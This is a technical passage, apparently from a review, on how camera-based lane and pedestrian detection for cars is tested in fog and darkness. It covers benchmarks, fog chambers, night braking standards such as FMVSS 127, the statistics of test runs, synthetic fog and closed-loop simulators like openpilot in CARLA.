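The three fog modules together add 2.0 points on FoggyLane and 0.8 on FoggyCULane. Moving from the small to the large version of the network adds more, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Edge enhancement, the module that most directly addresses the loss of edges, contributes the least. Its gain of 0.28 points on FoggyLane is too small to distinguish from chance with about 474 test images.

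The large version's lead of 2.95 points over CLRNet on FoggyLane is more convincing, but it comes from one small test set. The paper maps only three drives and does not say whether images from the same drive appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the test images may closely resemble the training images. The highest score in real fog is also well above the best CULane score without fog, which suggests that the FoggyLane scenes are easier in other ways.

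Zhang, Ma and colleagues claim a lead of 3.13 points in F1 averaged over a range of overlap thresholds, but their table gives 65.60 against 64.47, a lead of 1.13. Several detailed entries also appear twice under different estimators, so the comparisons here use the standard F1 scores and the totals.

The large version's F1 on FoggyLane falls as the overlap limit gets stricter. It is 95.04% at the usual IoU of 0.5 (which allows an offset of 10 pixels), 77.32% at 0.75 (4.3 pixels) and 45.02% at 0.85 (2.4 pixels).

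None of these scores isolates the effect of fog, because the paper gives no visibility in metres and every estimator had trained on foggy images. RESA, LaneATT, CLRNet, CondLaneNet and UFLD can be roughly compared, because each used the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, in both the clear and the foggy CULane results. They score 0.1 to 2.2 points lower on FoggyCULane. The losses may be small because the fog was thin, because training on foggy images worked, or both. A lane estimator trained only on clear images could do much worse. Nie and colleagues, whose work inspired the synthetic fog, raised recognition in light fog from 76.65% to 86.65% by adding foggy images to the training set.

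The large version processes 38 images a second on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a car. That is fast enough for a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, though it leaves less computing time for other perception programs.

### From a wrong line to a wrong path

Near the car, the lateral error of an estimated line is approximately

e(x) = e₀ + x·tan θ + ½·Δκ·x²

where e₀ is the error beside the car, θ the error in the line's direction and Δκ the error in its curvature. A direction error of 1 degree displaces the line by 17 cm at 10 m, 52 cm at 30 m and 87 cm at 50 m. At 50 m, the line is off by more than the 85 cm that the car in the earlier example has to spare on each side.

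Estimates of a lane line's direction become less accurate when the camera can't see the distant paint. Suppose the estimate of a straight line is off by 5 cm to the left at its near end, 6 m ahead, and by 5 cm to the right at its far end. If the far end is at 40 m, extending the line to 50 m gives an error of 8 cm there. If fog hides everything beyond 20 m, the same two end errors give an error of 26 cm at 50 m.

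How a lane-direction error affects steering depends on how long it lasts. An error in one frame has little effect if the next estimate corrects it. If the error stays at a constant angle θ and a simple controller steers towards the estimated lane centre a distance L ahead, the car settles about L·tan θ off centre. For L = 20 m and θ = 1 degree, that is about 35 cm. An estimate that alternates between a marking and a nearby seam in the road could make the car weave.

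### Lane F1 and closed-loop driving

An open-loop test compares the estimated lines with labels in recorded images. In a closed-loop test, the estimates steer a car, so each error changes the images the camera records next. Sato ran both tests for one estimator of each kind, on 100 one-second clips from drives faster than 48 km/h. The control software of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steered a simulated car, and the software altered the recorded images to match the car's new position. The score was the car's largest deviation from the lane centre within the second.

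| Estimator | F1 | Deviation | F1 after extra training | Deviation after extra training | F1 with patch | Deviation with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.84 | 0.20 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UFLD | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.84 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.86 | 0.13 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.85 | 0.14 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

The last two columns come from runs without the extra training, in which a patch on the road was designed to mislead the estimator. In the ordinary runs, F1 did not predict which estimator kept the car closest to the centre. PolyLaneNet's F1 was far below SCNN's, but its deviation was 1 cm smaller.

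F1 was more useful for a single estimator. Sato calculated the negative correlations mentioned earlier across each estimator's clips, measuring deviation in metres and reversing neither scale. Contrary to Sato's conclusion, clips with a higher F1 therefore tended to have smaller deviations. The extra training results also support this link, as PolyLaneNet and LaneATT gained the most in F1 and both reduced their deviation by 7 cm.

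With the patch on the road, F1 was only weakly related to deviation, or not related at all. PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 but also the smallest deviation, because its lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones. If fog causes similarly large errors, F1 may be a weak guide to steering there too, but the patch is a poor model of fog because it was designed to cause errors.

Sato also tested scores based on distances seen from above, which predicted deviation less well than a short steering simulation did. Distant points have the largest errors but little influence on steering within one second. They matter more on a longer drive at high speed, especially before a bend, so results from these one-second clips are not a reason to ignore them.

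Research on route planning supports the use of simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between driving scores and how far planned paths were from recorded ones (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). For eight planners, driving scores had a correlation of 0.90 with scores from the NAVSIM benchmark, which briefly simulates the planned path. The study covers whole planning systems and does not test lane F1.

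*LSM* (2024) proposes a safety score for lane detection that accounts for detection range and lateral error. In one comparison of two simulated towns, F1 was 0.42 in the first and 0.29 in the second, but the second town ranked higher on the safety score. The choice of score can therefore change which result looks better, although this example does not establish which score better predicts a crash.

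Even a score in metres can be too lenient. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark for three-dimensional lane detection that accepts a line if 75% of its points lie within 1.5 m of the true one. This tolerance is nearly twice the 85 cm the example car has to spare. *CoLD Fusion* (2025) notes that many papers give no error in metres.

### Weak markings and production cars

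Data from production cars confirm that low contrast can disrupt steering, though not specifically in fog. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) recorded lane-keeping systems on roads around Tampa, Florida, including at night and in heavy rain but not in fog. A later analysis of the expanded dataset, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre on fairly straight roads with clear markings. The main single factors in failures were faded markings, low contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp curves.

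In one of their examples, which resembles the loss of contrast in fog, a car on pale pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left while a truck passed on the left, and the driver had to take over. In daytime fog with V = 100 m, the example paint is only 8% brighter than the road at 50 m, but nearer paint would still guide the car.

Drivers may get no warning of such a failure. Yang and colleagues analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production models and compared the dashboard's lane status with the driver's steering and the confidence of a separate camera system. They estimate that the dashboard reported the lane as undetected in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive.

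They also examined seconds in which the dashboard showed a detected lane, the separate system had low confidence and the driver was not in control. Over the next three seconds, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more than when the dashboard and the separate system agreed. Some of that variation may be measurement error, because the position came from the same low-confidence camera system. Satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres would show how much the cars moved.

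## Testing in fog chambers and on test tracks

Natural fog rarely forms when testers need it and changes within minutes, so repeatable tests use artificial fog. Fog chambers produce it over a few tens of metres. Test tracks allow full driving speeds. Regulators and rating bodies use them for night tests, but only in clear air.

### Running a test in fog

Suppose a tester wants to check whether a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop for an adult pedestrian in daytime fog with V = 50 m. The car needs 21 m to stop and its camera sits 2 m behind the bumper, so the camera must detect the pedestrian from at least 23 m away. The tester can place a dummy at six distances between 10 and 40 m from the camera, including 23 m, to find where detection starts to fail. The dummy needs at least one dark outfit and one pale one, plus reflective workwear for night tests.

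Carrying a large object can lower a pedestrian's detection score more than fog does. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* reports a test in which 100 people walked through a street scene in a fog chamber. In clear air, the detector's score (the area under its precision–recall curve) was 35% lower for people carrying a large object, such as a cardboard box or an open umbrella, than for people carrying nothing. Fog with a visibility of 23 m lowered the score for people carrying nothing by 14%, from 0.74 to 0.64. Part of the loss with large objects comes from the labels, because the labelled box included the object and a detection needed an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.7 with it, so a box drawn tightly around the person could count as an error.

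Tests with a stationary car and dummy are the easiest to repeat, but they don't cover motion blur, tracking or braking. Runs at driving speed cover all three, if the fog chamber is long enough for the car to stop.

At night, the tester should measure the light in lux at the dummy, with the meter facing the car. The measurements should be taken at both shin and chest height because low beams light the two so unequally. Measuring with the headlights both on and off separates the car's light from the surrounding light.

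The tester then fills the hall with fog and measures its visibility. A meter at the side of the hall samples only the air around it, while the camera looks through all the fog between it and the dummy. A black panel and a white panel beside the dummy solve this by day. The contrast between them in fog, divided by their contrast in clear air, gives the transmission along the camera's own line of sight, so

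V = −3d ÷ ln(contrast in fog ÷ contrast in clear air)

If panels 20 m away differ by 150 brightness units in clear air and 45 in fog, the ratio is 0.3 and the visibility V is 50 m. The calculation needs raw sensor values taken at the same exposure, because cameras usually brighten the dark parts of a finished picture more than the light parts.

Small changes in visibility have a large effect on the contrast of distant objects. In the PAVIN tests, fog set to 23 m varied between 19 and 26 m, which leaves between 6% and 13% of the contrast at the far end of the scene, 18 m away. The detector's score stayed within 8% of its reference value when visibility was between 22 and 26 m, but differed by up to 15% when visibility fell below 22 m. Testers should therefore log visibility throughout each run and decide beforehand how much drift makes a run invalid.

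Each repeat should use a fresh filling of fog, with the distances in random order. Otherwise, a slow change in the fog can look like an effect of distance. Runs without a dummy show how often the system raises false alarms. The tester reports misses separately for each distance. At PAVIN, distance made no difference to the score in clear air, but in fog with 23 m visibility the score was clearly worse for people 18 m away than for people 9.5 m away.

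### Two fog halls and their droplets

Much of the evidence described so far from tests with real droplets comes from PAVIN, which the French research institute Cerema runs in Clermont-Ferrand, and from the CARISSMA hall in Ingolstadt. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) describes the hall in more detail than the earlier camera studies do, although it reports tests of only radar and lidar.

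| | PAVIN | CARISSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Space for fog tests | 30 m long, 5.5 m wide, 2.2 m high | 1,260 m² |
| Greatest target distance | about 18 m | 44 m, or 50 m in the MuFoRa recordings |
| Visibility settings | 10 m and 23 m | 6 m and 20 m |
| Measured range | 19 to 26 m at the 23 m setting | 5 to 7 m and 17 to 23 m |
| Pedestrians | 100 people, each walking the route twice | one adult dummy at eight distances |

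Both studies used very dense fog. At PAVIN's 10 m setting, people disappeared from the camera image halfway down the scene. The researchers had to use a thermal camera to label them, and left that setting out of most of their analysis. At CARISSMA, a visibility of 20 m would leave about 0.1% of the contrast at 44 m, so a camera test there needs thinner fog.

Weihmayr and colleagues recorded each condition for five seconds, which is short for drifting fog. At the 20 m visibility setting, the visibility they measured varied enough that an object 15 m away would keep anywhere from 7% to 14% of its contrast.

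Neither hall is long enough to test a car that needs 69 m to stop from 100 km/h. By day, a tester can partly imitate a longer distance. A pedestrian 18 m away in fog with V = 30 m keeps the same 17% of contrast as one 60 m away with V = 100 m, and shrinking the image to 30% of its width makes the two equally tall in pixels. However, shrinking the image averages out noise that would hide a real distant pedestrian. The method fails at night because light from the headlights also weakens with the square of distance.

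Droplet size is another source of doubt about fog made in test halls. Visibility depends mainly on the total cross-section of the droplets in the air, so many small droplets can give the same visibility as fewer large ones. If the diameter is halved, it takes four times as many droplets to keep visibility the same. The two fogs would still look different around a lamp, because small droplets scatter light over wider angles. The central cone of deflected light reaches about 19 degrees from the light's original direction for droplets 2 micrometres across, and about 2 degrees for droplets 20 micrometres across.

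The mix of droplet sizes in hall fog also changes as the fog clears. In still air, a droplet 20 micrometres across falls 2.2 m, the height of the PAVIN hall, in about three minutes, while one 2 micrometres across takes about five hours. Evaporation has the opposite effect, removing the smallest droplets first. Once spraying stops, no new droplets form to replace those lost, as they can in natural fog. In a test filmed while the fog thins, droplet size may therefore change along with visibility.

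Cerema calibrates droplet size in its PAVIN fog chamber. Weihmayr and colleagues report only the visibility of their fog, and they argue that repeatability matters more than the difference between artificial and natural fog. Their argument is reasonable for comparing two sensors in the same hall, but it is a weaker basis for claiming a detection distance on a real road, especially at night, when lamps and headlights make the scattering angle matter.

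### Pedestrian tests in the dark

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, sets legal requirements for performance at night. IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, award ratings that are not legally binding.

The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* allows at most 0.2 lux of surrounding light at the road surface in the dark tests. Testers run the car with low beams and separately with high beams, and it must not touch the pedestrian dummy. According to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, the dummy crosses from either side, stands in the car's path or walks along it.

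Driving Vision News, a trade publication on vehicle lighting, compares these tests with those of a programme that appears from its description to be Euro NCAP. The programme's night tests use street lamps and low beams, except for one that uses high beams and no street lamps, with the pedestrian ahead in the car's path.

| | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP | IIHS night rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street lighting | none | in all but one test | none |
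| Headlights | low and high beams, separately | low beams under street lamps, high beams without them | low and high beams, separately |
| Speed | braking must work between 10 and 73 km/h | up to 60 km/h for braking in the unlit test | 20 to 60 km/h |
| Dummy | crosses, stands or walks along the path | crosses or walks along the path | crosses, or is ahead facing away |
| Result | no contact | points | points for speed reduction |

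The hardest combination for a camera is a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in front of a car on low beams. In Kidd and Spivey's clothing study, the Honda braked for a dummy in black without street lighting only when its high beams were on. The US standard and the IIHS tests both include this combination, but the European tests that Driving Vision News describes do not, so a good European night score is weak evidence of how a car will perform on unlit roads.

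The pass criteria also differ. A car that slows from 40 to 10 km/h before hitting the dummy can earn points in a rating but fails the US standard. The standard also tests for unnecessary braking. When the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked vehicles, any extra deceleration must stay below 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²). Neither test reproduces the image noise or bright reflections that might cause a false alarm at night.

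None of these tests is run in fog. FMVSS 127 rules out testing when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. IIHS runs its rating tests in clear weather, and Euro NCAP's protocols up to 2025 required visibility of more than 1 km. The draft international standard for pedestrian braking tests, ISO/DIS 22733-2, also specifies clear weather and a single certified dummy, according to the PAVIN study.

The night procedures do not score lane keeping either. The US standard allows its braking tests to be run with no lines, one line or two near the car's path, but the lines are only part of the setting. Euro NCAP tests lane support separately, and up to 2025 it did so in daylight. In December 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, decided to add lane keeping assist to its own rating programme from model year 2026, but it later postponed the change by one model year (Federal Register, 2025). Buyers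 who want evidence of lane keeping in darkness or fog will have to ask the manufacturer.

### The legal status of the US standard

In March 2022, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, petitioned for a requirement that pedestrian AEB work at night. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) gives two reasons: more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, and IIHS's crash study found virtually no benefit from existing systems in those conditions. It also cites one Toyota's large speed reductions in IIHS's night tests as proof that better systems are possible. One good result out of eight cars shows that they are possible, but it doesn't show how soon every manufacturer could match it.

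NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, including the dark tests, in May 2024. After manufacturers asked the agency to reconsider, it published an amendment that November. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists the changes, which included correcting an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the standard as largely unchanged. The manufacturers' association sued in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025.

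New vehicles must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts it. Land Line's *NHTSA* reported the new dates as final. The headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, also gives that impression, but the text describes a proposed rule.

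NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how far the cars fell short or how much darkness contributed. The industry's best-known objection is to a different requirement, that cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead from speeds of up to 100 km/h. The manufacturers' association calls this unrealistic in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

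### How many runs are enough

To claim with 95% confidence that a system misses the pedestrian in fewer than 5% of runs under fixed conditions, a tester needs 59 independent runs without a miss. If the system misses in a share p of runs, the probability of n runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, this is 5.1% after 58 runs and 4.85% after 59.

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a miss. A miss rate below 1% takes 299 such runs, and one below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the tester decides in advance to allow one miss, showing a miss rate below 5% takes 93 runs. Restarting the count after a miss, without changing the system, makes the result look better than it is.

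Most published tests are far smaller. At the same confidence level, three runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and five with a rate of up to 45%. Small tests can still expose a bad system, since one that fails three runs out of three clearly has a problem, but they are much less able to show that a system is good.

The 59 runs also cover only the conditions tested, so making a separate claim at each of six distances would need 354 clean runs. If every run uses the same dummy in the same jacket, the result applies only to that combination, and a claim about pedestrians in general needs a varied sample of people. The PAVIN study found that 15 randomly chosen people were enough to keep the variation in its average score below 10%, which indicates a stable average but does not establish a low miss rate.

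Video seems to offer an easy way to reach 59, since a camera taking 20 pictures a second records that many in three seconds. But successive frames show the same person, clothes and background through almost the same fog. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. For n frames whose results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent frames is

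n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, a thousand frames from one run are worth about 10 independent ones, and further filming adds almost nothing.

Successive frames in a test run add little new information. In measurements at PAVIN, each pedestrian's walk gave about 1,000 frames, but using only one frame in 20 left the score practically unchanged. Even frames a second apart are not independent, because they show the same person in the same filling of fog. The safest method is to count one result per run, such as whether the system detected the pedestrian while the car was still farther away than its stopping distance and kept detecting them from then on.

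### Conditions the tests leave out

Most dummies stand or walk upright. A person who has fallen, is bending over a bicycle or is sitting on the kerb has a different outline, and a detector may have been trained on few images of such people. The PAVIN recordings include people sitting at a picnic table, but these indoor scenes add only a little of the variety found on a street.

The US standard also sets easier conditions than many roads present. The track is dry with high grip and the windscreen in front of the camera is clean, whereas in fog the road and windscreen may both be wet. Nothing stands within 7.4 m of the car's path unless the test calls for it. In one scenario a child crosses from behind parked vehicles, but only in daylight. The dark tests include no parked cars that hide the pedestrian's legs and no rows of oncoming headlights.

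The tests also lack worn lane markings. PAVIN's street scene had painted strips on the ground, but the study scored only pedestrian detection. A 30 m hall fits only two or three dashes of the American pattern, too few to test whether a lane estimator can follow a faint line into a bend.

Fog chambers aim for even fog, but fog on a real road can lie in separate banks. For example, visibility might be 200 m around the car but only 20 m in a 10 m deep bank between the car and a pedestrian 40 m away. Using a meter on the car, a tester would calculate that 55% of the pedestrian's contrast remains, but the true figure is 14%. A tester could reproduce this by filling only part of a chamber with fog and measuring the visibility in each part separately.

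## Testing with recorded images, synthetic fog and simulators

Because fog chambers are short and the official track tests take place in clear air, testers also use recorded images, clear images with synthetic fog added, and simulators. The conclusions they can draw depend on the method.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Images recorded in real fog or darkness | How often a detector misses labelled people in those images | Whether the car would have stopped |
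| Fog computed onto clear images | How a result changes with fog density in an otherwise identical scene | Performance in real fog, unless someone has checked the computed fog against it |
| Closed-loop simulator | Whether perception errors lead to a collision or a drift out of the lane | How often that would happen on real roads |

### Images recorded on the road

Recordings contain real droplets, headlights and sensor noise, but testers don't control the scene. ACDC's clear-weather images of the same places reduce this problem, but only the road and buildings are the same in each pair. The pedestrians differ, so a tester cannot check whether a detector would have found the same person in clear air.

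Fog is also scarce in recordings. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 km around Beijing in one winter and labelled 10,117 frames in 151 sequences of about 20 seconds each. Only 1,604 frames show fog. At the average of 67 frames per sequence, these come from about 24 sequences, so they provide far fewer than 1,604 independent tests.

Labels can also hide misses. Someone who draws boxes on a foggy image leaves out any pedestrian they cannot see, so a detector that misses the same pedestrian is not penalized. Wang and colleagues instead used lidar data to place their labels, out to 100 m. These labels don't depend on the camera, but fog still affects them because it weakens lidar too.

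### Computing fog onto a clear image

Most synthetic fog for driving images uses the formula introduced earlier, I = J·t + A·(1 − t). The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the distance d for every pixel, using two cameras, lidar or a network that estimates depth, and fill any gaps.
2. Choose a visibility V, set β = 3/V and calculate t = exp(−βd) for every pixel.
3. Estimate the atmospheric light A, usually from a bright area near the horizon.
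4. Calculate the new brightness I for every pixel and colour.

The labels stay valid, so one labelled image can be reused at several fog densities with the same pedestrian, clothes and pose. Any difference between the scores at V = 100 m and V = 50 m must then come from the computed fog. Recorded images almost never allow such a controlled comparison.

The synthetic fog is only as accurate as the depth map. If two cameras are 20 cm apart and each has a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an object at 100 m shifts by 3 pixels between their images. An error of half a pixel in that shift puts the object at 86 m or 120 m. With V = 100 m, the formula then leaves 7.6% or 2.7% of the object's contrast instead of 5%.

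Depth errors at outlines can do more harm. Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 m away in front of a wall at 80 m, again with V = 100 m. If the depth map makes the pedestrian a few pixels too wide, a strip of wall around the body gets the fog for 40 m and keeps 30% of its contrast instead of 9%. The strip forms an outline that does not exist in real fog, and a detector can use it to find the person. If the depth map misses the pedestrian, the body gets the fog for 80 m and almost disappears.

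Many depth maps store the distance along the camera's axis, but the formula needs the distance along the line of sight. At the edge of a 65-degree field of view, where a pedestrian about to cross may stand, the line of sight is 19% longer. Using the stored value makes the fog there too thin.

Another error comes from applying the formula directly to an ordinary photograph. The formula describes amounts of light, but a photograph stores values that the camera has adjusted to brighten dark tones. In the earlier example of a dark pedestrian at 50 m in fog with V = 100 m, the pedestrian differs from the road by about 6 of 255 grey levels if the tester applies the formula to the light values and then converts the result to a photograph. If the tester applies it directly to a photograph with a typical brightness curve (a gamma of 2.2), the difference is about 13 levels, so the pedestrian is about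 twice as distinct as they should be.

The formula also assumes the same fog everywhere, so it cannot reproduce a fog bank between the car and a pedestrian.

Night images cause the most trouble because they contain no sensible value for A. In the earlier night example, a road pixel collected 100 electrons and a full pixel held 30,000. If the software takes A from a saturated street lamp, the veil at 50 m adds about 23,000 electrons to every pixel and turns the dark scene grey. If it takes A from the black sky, there is no veil, and the pedestrian stays 67% darker than the road however thick the fog is. In both cases, the formula also accounts for only one of the two trips that headlight light makes through the fog. A benchmark made by adding fog to an existing benchmark, such as FoggyCULane, can have these faults in its night images.

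### Fog settings in percent

Some tools set fog as a percentage, which doesn't correspond to a fixed visibility in metres. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a visibility of 30 m for a fog setting of 80% in the CARLA simulator. If β rose in proportion to the percentage, visibility would be 60 m at 40% and 160 m at 15%. But CARLA has separate settings for the distance at which fog begins and for how it thins with height, so the same percentage can produce different visibilities.

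A tester can measure visibility in simulated fog with the panel method from the fog chamber, placing virtual panels 20 m and 40 m ahead of the camera. The share of contrast left at 40 m should always be the square of the share left at 20 m. If it is not, no single visibility describes the fog, so a result in percent cannot support a claim in metres.

### How far synthetic results carry over

Real and simulated fog matched best in a fog chamber that the researchers knew in detail. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, the *Journal of Imaging* study of 100 people in the chamber, also tested its pedestrian detector in a computer model of the chamber. Real and simulated results differed by less than 10% for every factor examined.

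That is close, but the fog effect itself was not much larger, at 14% for people carrying nothing, so a simulation that is off by nearly 10% could hide most of the loss or almost double it. The agreement was also shown only at distances up to about 18 m, in a hall with fixed walls and lighting.

*S2R-Bench* gives a less favourable result on roads. Wang and colleagues compared real fog with the output of four published simulation methods. They used SMOKE, a detector that estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image, and reported its average precision for cars only. They trained it once on clear images and once on real images taken in bad weather and other difficult conditions.

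| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on real adverse images |
|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 7.9% | 21.5% |
| Fog from 3D_Corruptions_AD | 29.9% | 18.9% |
| Fog from MultiCorrupt | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Fog from RoboDepth | 30.6% | 20.0% |
| Fog from Robo3D | 38.8% | 25.1% |

The Robo3D row probably shows images without any fog. The clear-trained detector also scored exactly 38.8% on Robo3D's versions of snow, glare and blur, so the method seems to have left the camera images unchanged. If 38.8% is the clear-weather score, the detector lost 21% to 41% of its accuracy in the other three kinds of simulated fog and 80% in real fog.

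Wang and colleagues made the simulated images from their clear sequences but recorded the real fog on other drives, so part of the 80% may come from harder traffic scenes. That part seems modest, since the figure in the same fog was 21.5% for a detector trained on real adverse images (right-hand column). That detector may also have benefited from training on images of similar roads.

The paper counts a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the score in real fog. By that rule, all the simulated fogs fail with the detector trained on clear images, while the three that changed the images pass with the other detector. A simulation that matches reality for one detector may be badly wrong for another, so testers have to repeat the comparison with the detector used in the car.

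Part of the mismatch may come from how the fog was made. The paper's stated method for camera images is the fog function of the imgaug image library. That function uses no depth map, so a distant car does not necessarily lose more contrast than a near one.

Wang and colleagues also trained SMOKE on simulated images, and it then scored 1.8% in real fog. This result is weak evidence about synthetic training in general, because the detector had hardly learned to find cars. Even on simulated fog it scored only 3 to 9%. Several of its scores were exactly 9.09%, or one eleventh, which is the average precision calculated at 11 recall levels when a detector succeeds at only the lowest level.

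### Raising the severity until a detector fails

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) find the fog level at which a detector fails on each image, rather than testing a few fixed levels. They record the detector's output on the clear image, then add fog in steps of 2.5% of the tool's maximum until the object's detected class changes or its box no longer overlaps the original sufficiently. The percentage at that step is the first failure coefficient, and the detector's score is the average of this coefficient over all images.

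Researchers tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, with simulated fog, darkness and five other conditions. The last fog column below is an estimate that assumes normally distributed failure points.

| Detector | Fog: average first failure | Fog: standard deviation | Fog level by which 5% of images fail | Darkness: average first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
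| Faster R-CNN | 70% | 18% | 40% | 99% |
| YOLOv11s | 61% | 28% | 16% | 91% |
| YOLOv5s | 59% | 26% | 16% | 89% |
| Detectron2 | 54% | 25% | 13% | 89% |

Pettersen and Zhu conclude that Faster R-CNN becomes unreliable above 70% fog. That figure is an average, so it is a poor safety limit: detection has already failed in about half the images by then. If failure in one image in 20 were acceptable, the limit would be about 40% for Faster R-CNN and 16% for the two YOLO versions. These percentages can't be converted to metres of visibility, because Automold, the software that added the fog, does not use visibility or a depth map.

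The thresholds also do not apply to pedestrians. The test tracks only the best-recognised object in each image, which may be a large nearby car, so a detector could miss every pedestrian and still pass.

The darkness results are even less realistic, though the paper concludes from them that the detectors can work effectively at night. Darkening a daylight photograph does not add the noise of a night image. Dividing all the stored values by ten leaves the signal-to-noise ratio almost unchanged, but if the camera had received a tenth of the light, the ratio would have fallen to about a third. The simulation also leaves out headlights.

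In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu used the method to measure how training on synthetic bad weather affected a student racing team's detectors, which had to find traffic cones beside a track. Without this training, the average first failure over the seven conditions was 83.9%. Training on all seven raised it to 89.6%, but further rounds lowered it slightly.

The gain came mainly from bright light and sun flare, where the average first failure rose from 65% to 92.5% in the best version. Results improved by 2 to 5 points in rain and darkness, got worse in snow, and showed no consistent change in fog. These gains may overstate the improvement in real weather, since training and testing used the same kinds of computed effects. The improved version was also trained on extra images of orange cones, so weather training may not account for the whole difference.

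### When perception steers the car

In a closed-loop simulator, a small perception error may have no effect on the drive. Li and colleagues give the example of a vehicle 30 m away whose bounding box is much too small, an error that need not change the planned path. Other errors grow as the drive continues. If the car brakes late for a pedestrian, it is closer to the pedestrian in the next image and has less time to stop.

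The simulator and the driving software must share one clock. Detailed graphics can slow the simulator to half of real-time speed while the software keeps running at normal speed. A response that takes the software half a second then lasts only a quarter of a second in the simulation. At 50 km/h, the car appears to stop 3.5 m sooner than it would in reality. Li and colleagues avoid this by making the software use the simulator's clock instead of the computer's.

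#### openpilot with a real car in the loop

Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, connected a real Toyota RAV4 to the CARLA simulator. The car stood on rollers while openpilot received the virtual camera images and controlled its accelerator, brakes and steering. The measured wheel speeds and steering angle moved the virtual car, so the real car's delays affected every later image. The researchers switched off the radar, leaving openpilot with only the camera. They repeated the tests with a fully simulated car.

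In the stopping test, the car approached a stationary black saloon or an ambulance at 30 mph (48 km/h). The conditions included a clear evening, low sun, night with headlights, and CARLA's heaviest rain with 15% fog. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or near-collision. The fully simulated car responded faster, and testing it alone would have revealed little of this danger.

The black saloon at night led to the weakest braking and to collisions. Rain with fog was safer than a clear evening for the same saloon, so the results do not support a simple ranking of weather. The results matched openpilot's distance errors more closely. The more it overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, the closer the car came to hitting it (a correlation of −0.89 over 45 runs). Those runs are five repeats of nine combinations of vehicle and condition, so it is fairer to treat the sample size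 as nine.

In the lane test, openpilot followed a moving vehicle for 695 m. With the real car, it generally stayed as close to the lane centre as a human driver did, or closer. This is a weak standard, because the human drove by watching CARLA's video on a screen. The average distance from the lane centre correlated strongly (0.90) with the position that openpilot's vision model predicted half a second ahead. At 48 km/h, the car travels only about 7 m in half a second, and fog barely affects the visibility of markings that close, so the result is not evidence that openpilot can follow distant markings in fog.

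Beck and colleagues also raised the fog setting from 5% to 100% in 95 runs with the heaviest rain and the ambulance ahead. In these runs, the virtual car followed a recorded path, and openpilot's vision model only estimated the distance. The estimates hardly changed up to about 40% fog, then grew steadily worse. The researchers compared these estimates with the earlier runs on the rollers and estimated that collisions would begin above about 60% fog.

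Nobody observed those collisions, because openpilot did not control the car during the sweep. The 60% figure is also for a large vehicle with reflective markings. The tests included no pedestrians, who cover far fewer pixels.

#### Searching for failures in fog

Li and colleagues used a program to search for dangerous situations in simulation. It keeps the fog at 80% and changes the other road users, their speeds, the height of the sun and the water on the road. After each simulation, it favours changes that cause more detection errors or bring another road user closer to the car. In tests of Apollo, an open-source driving system, it found about four times as many failures in 100 simulations as an older search program.

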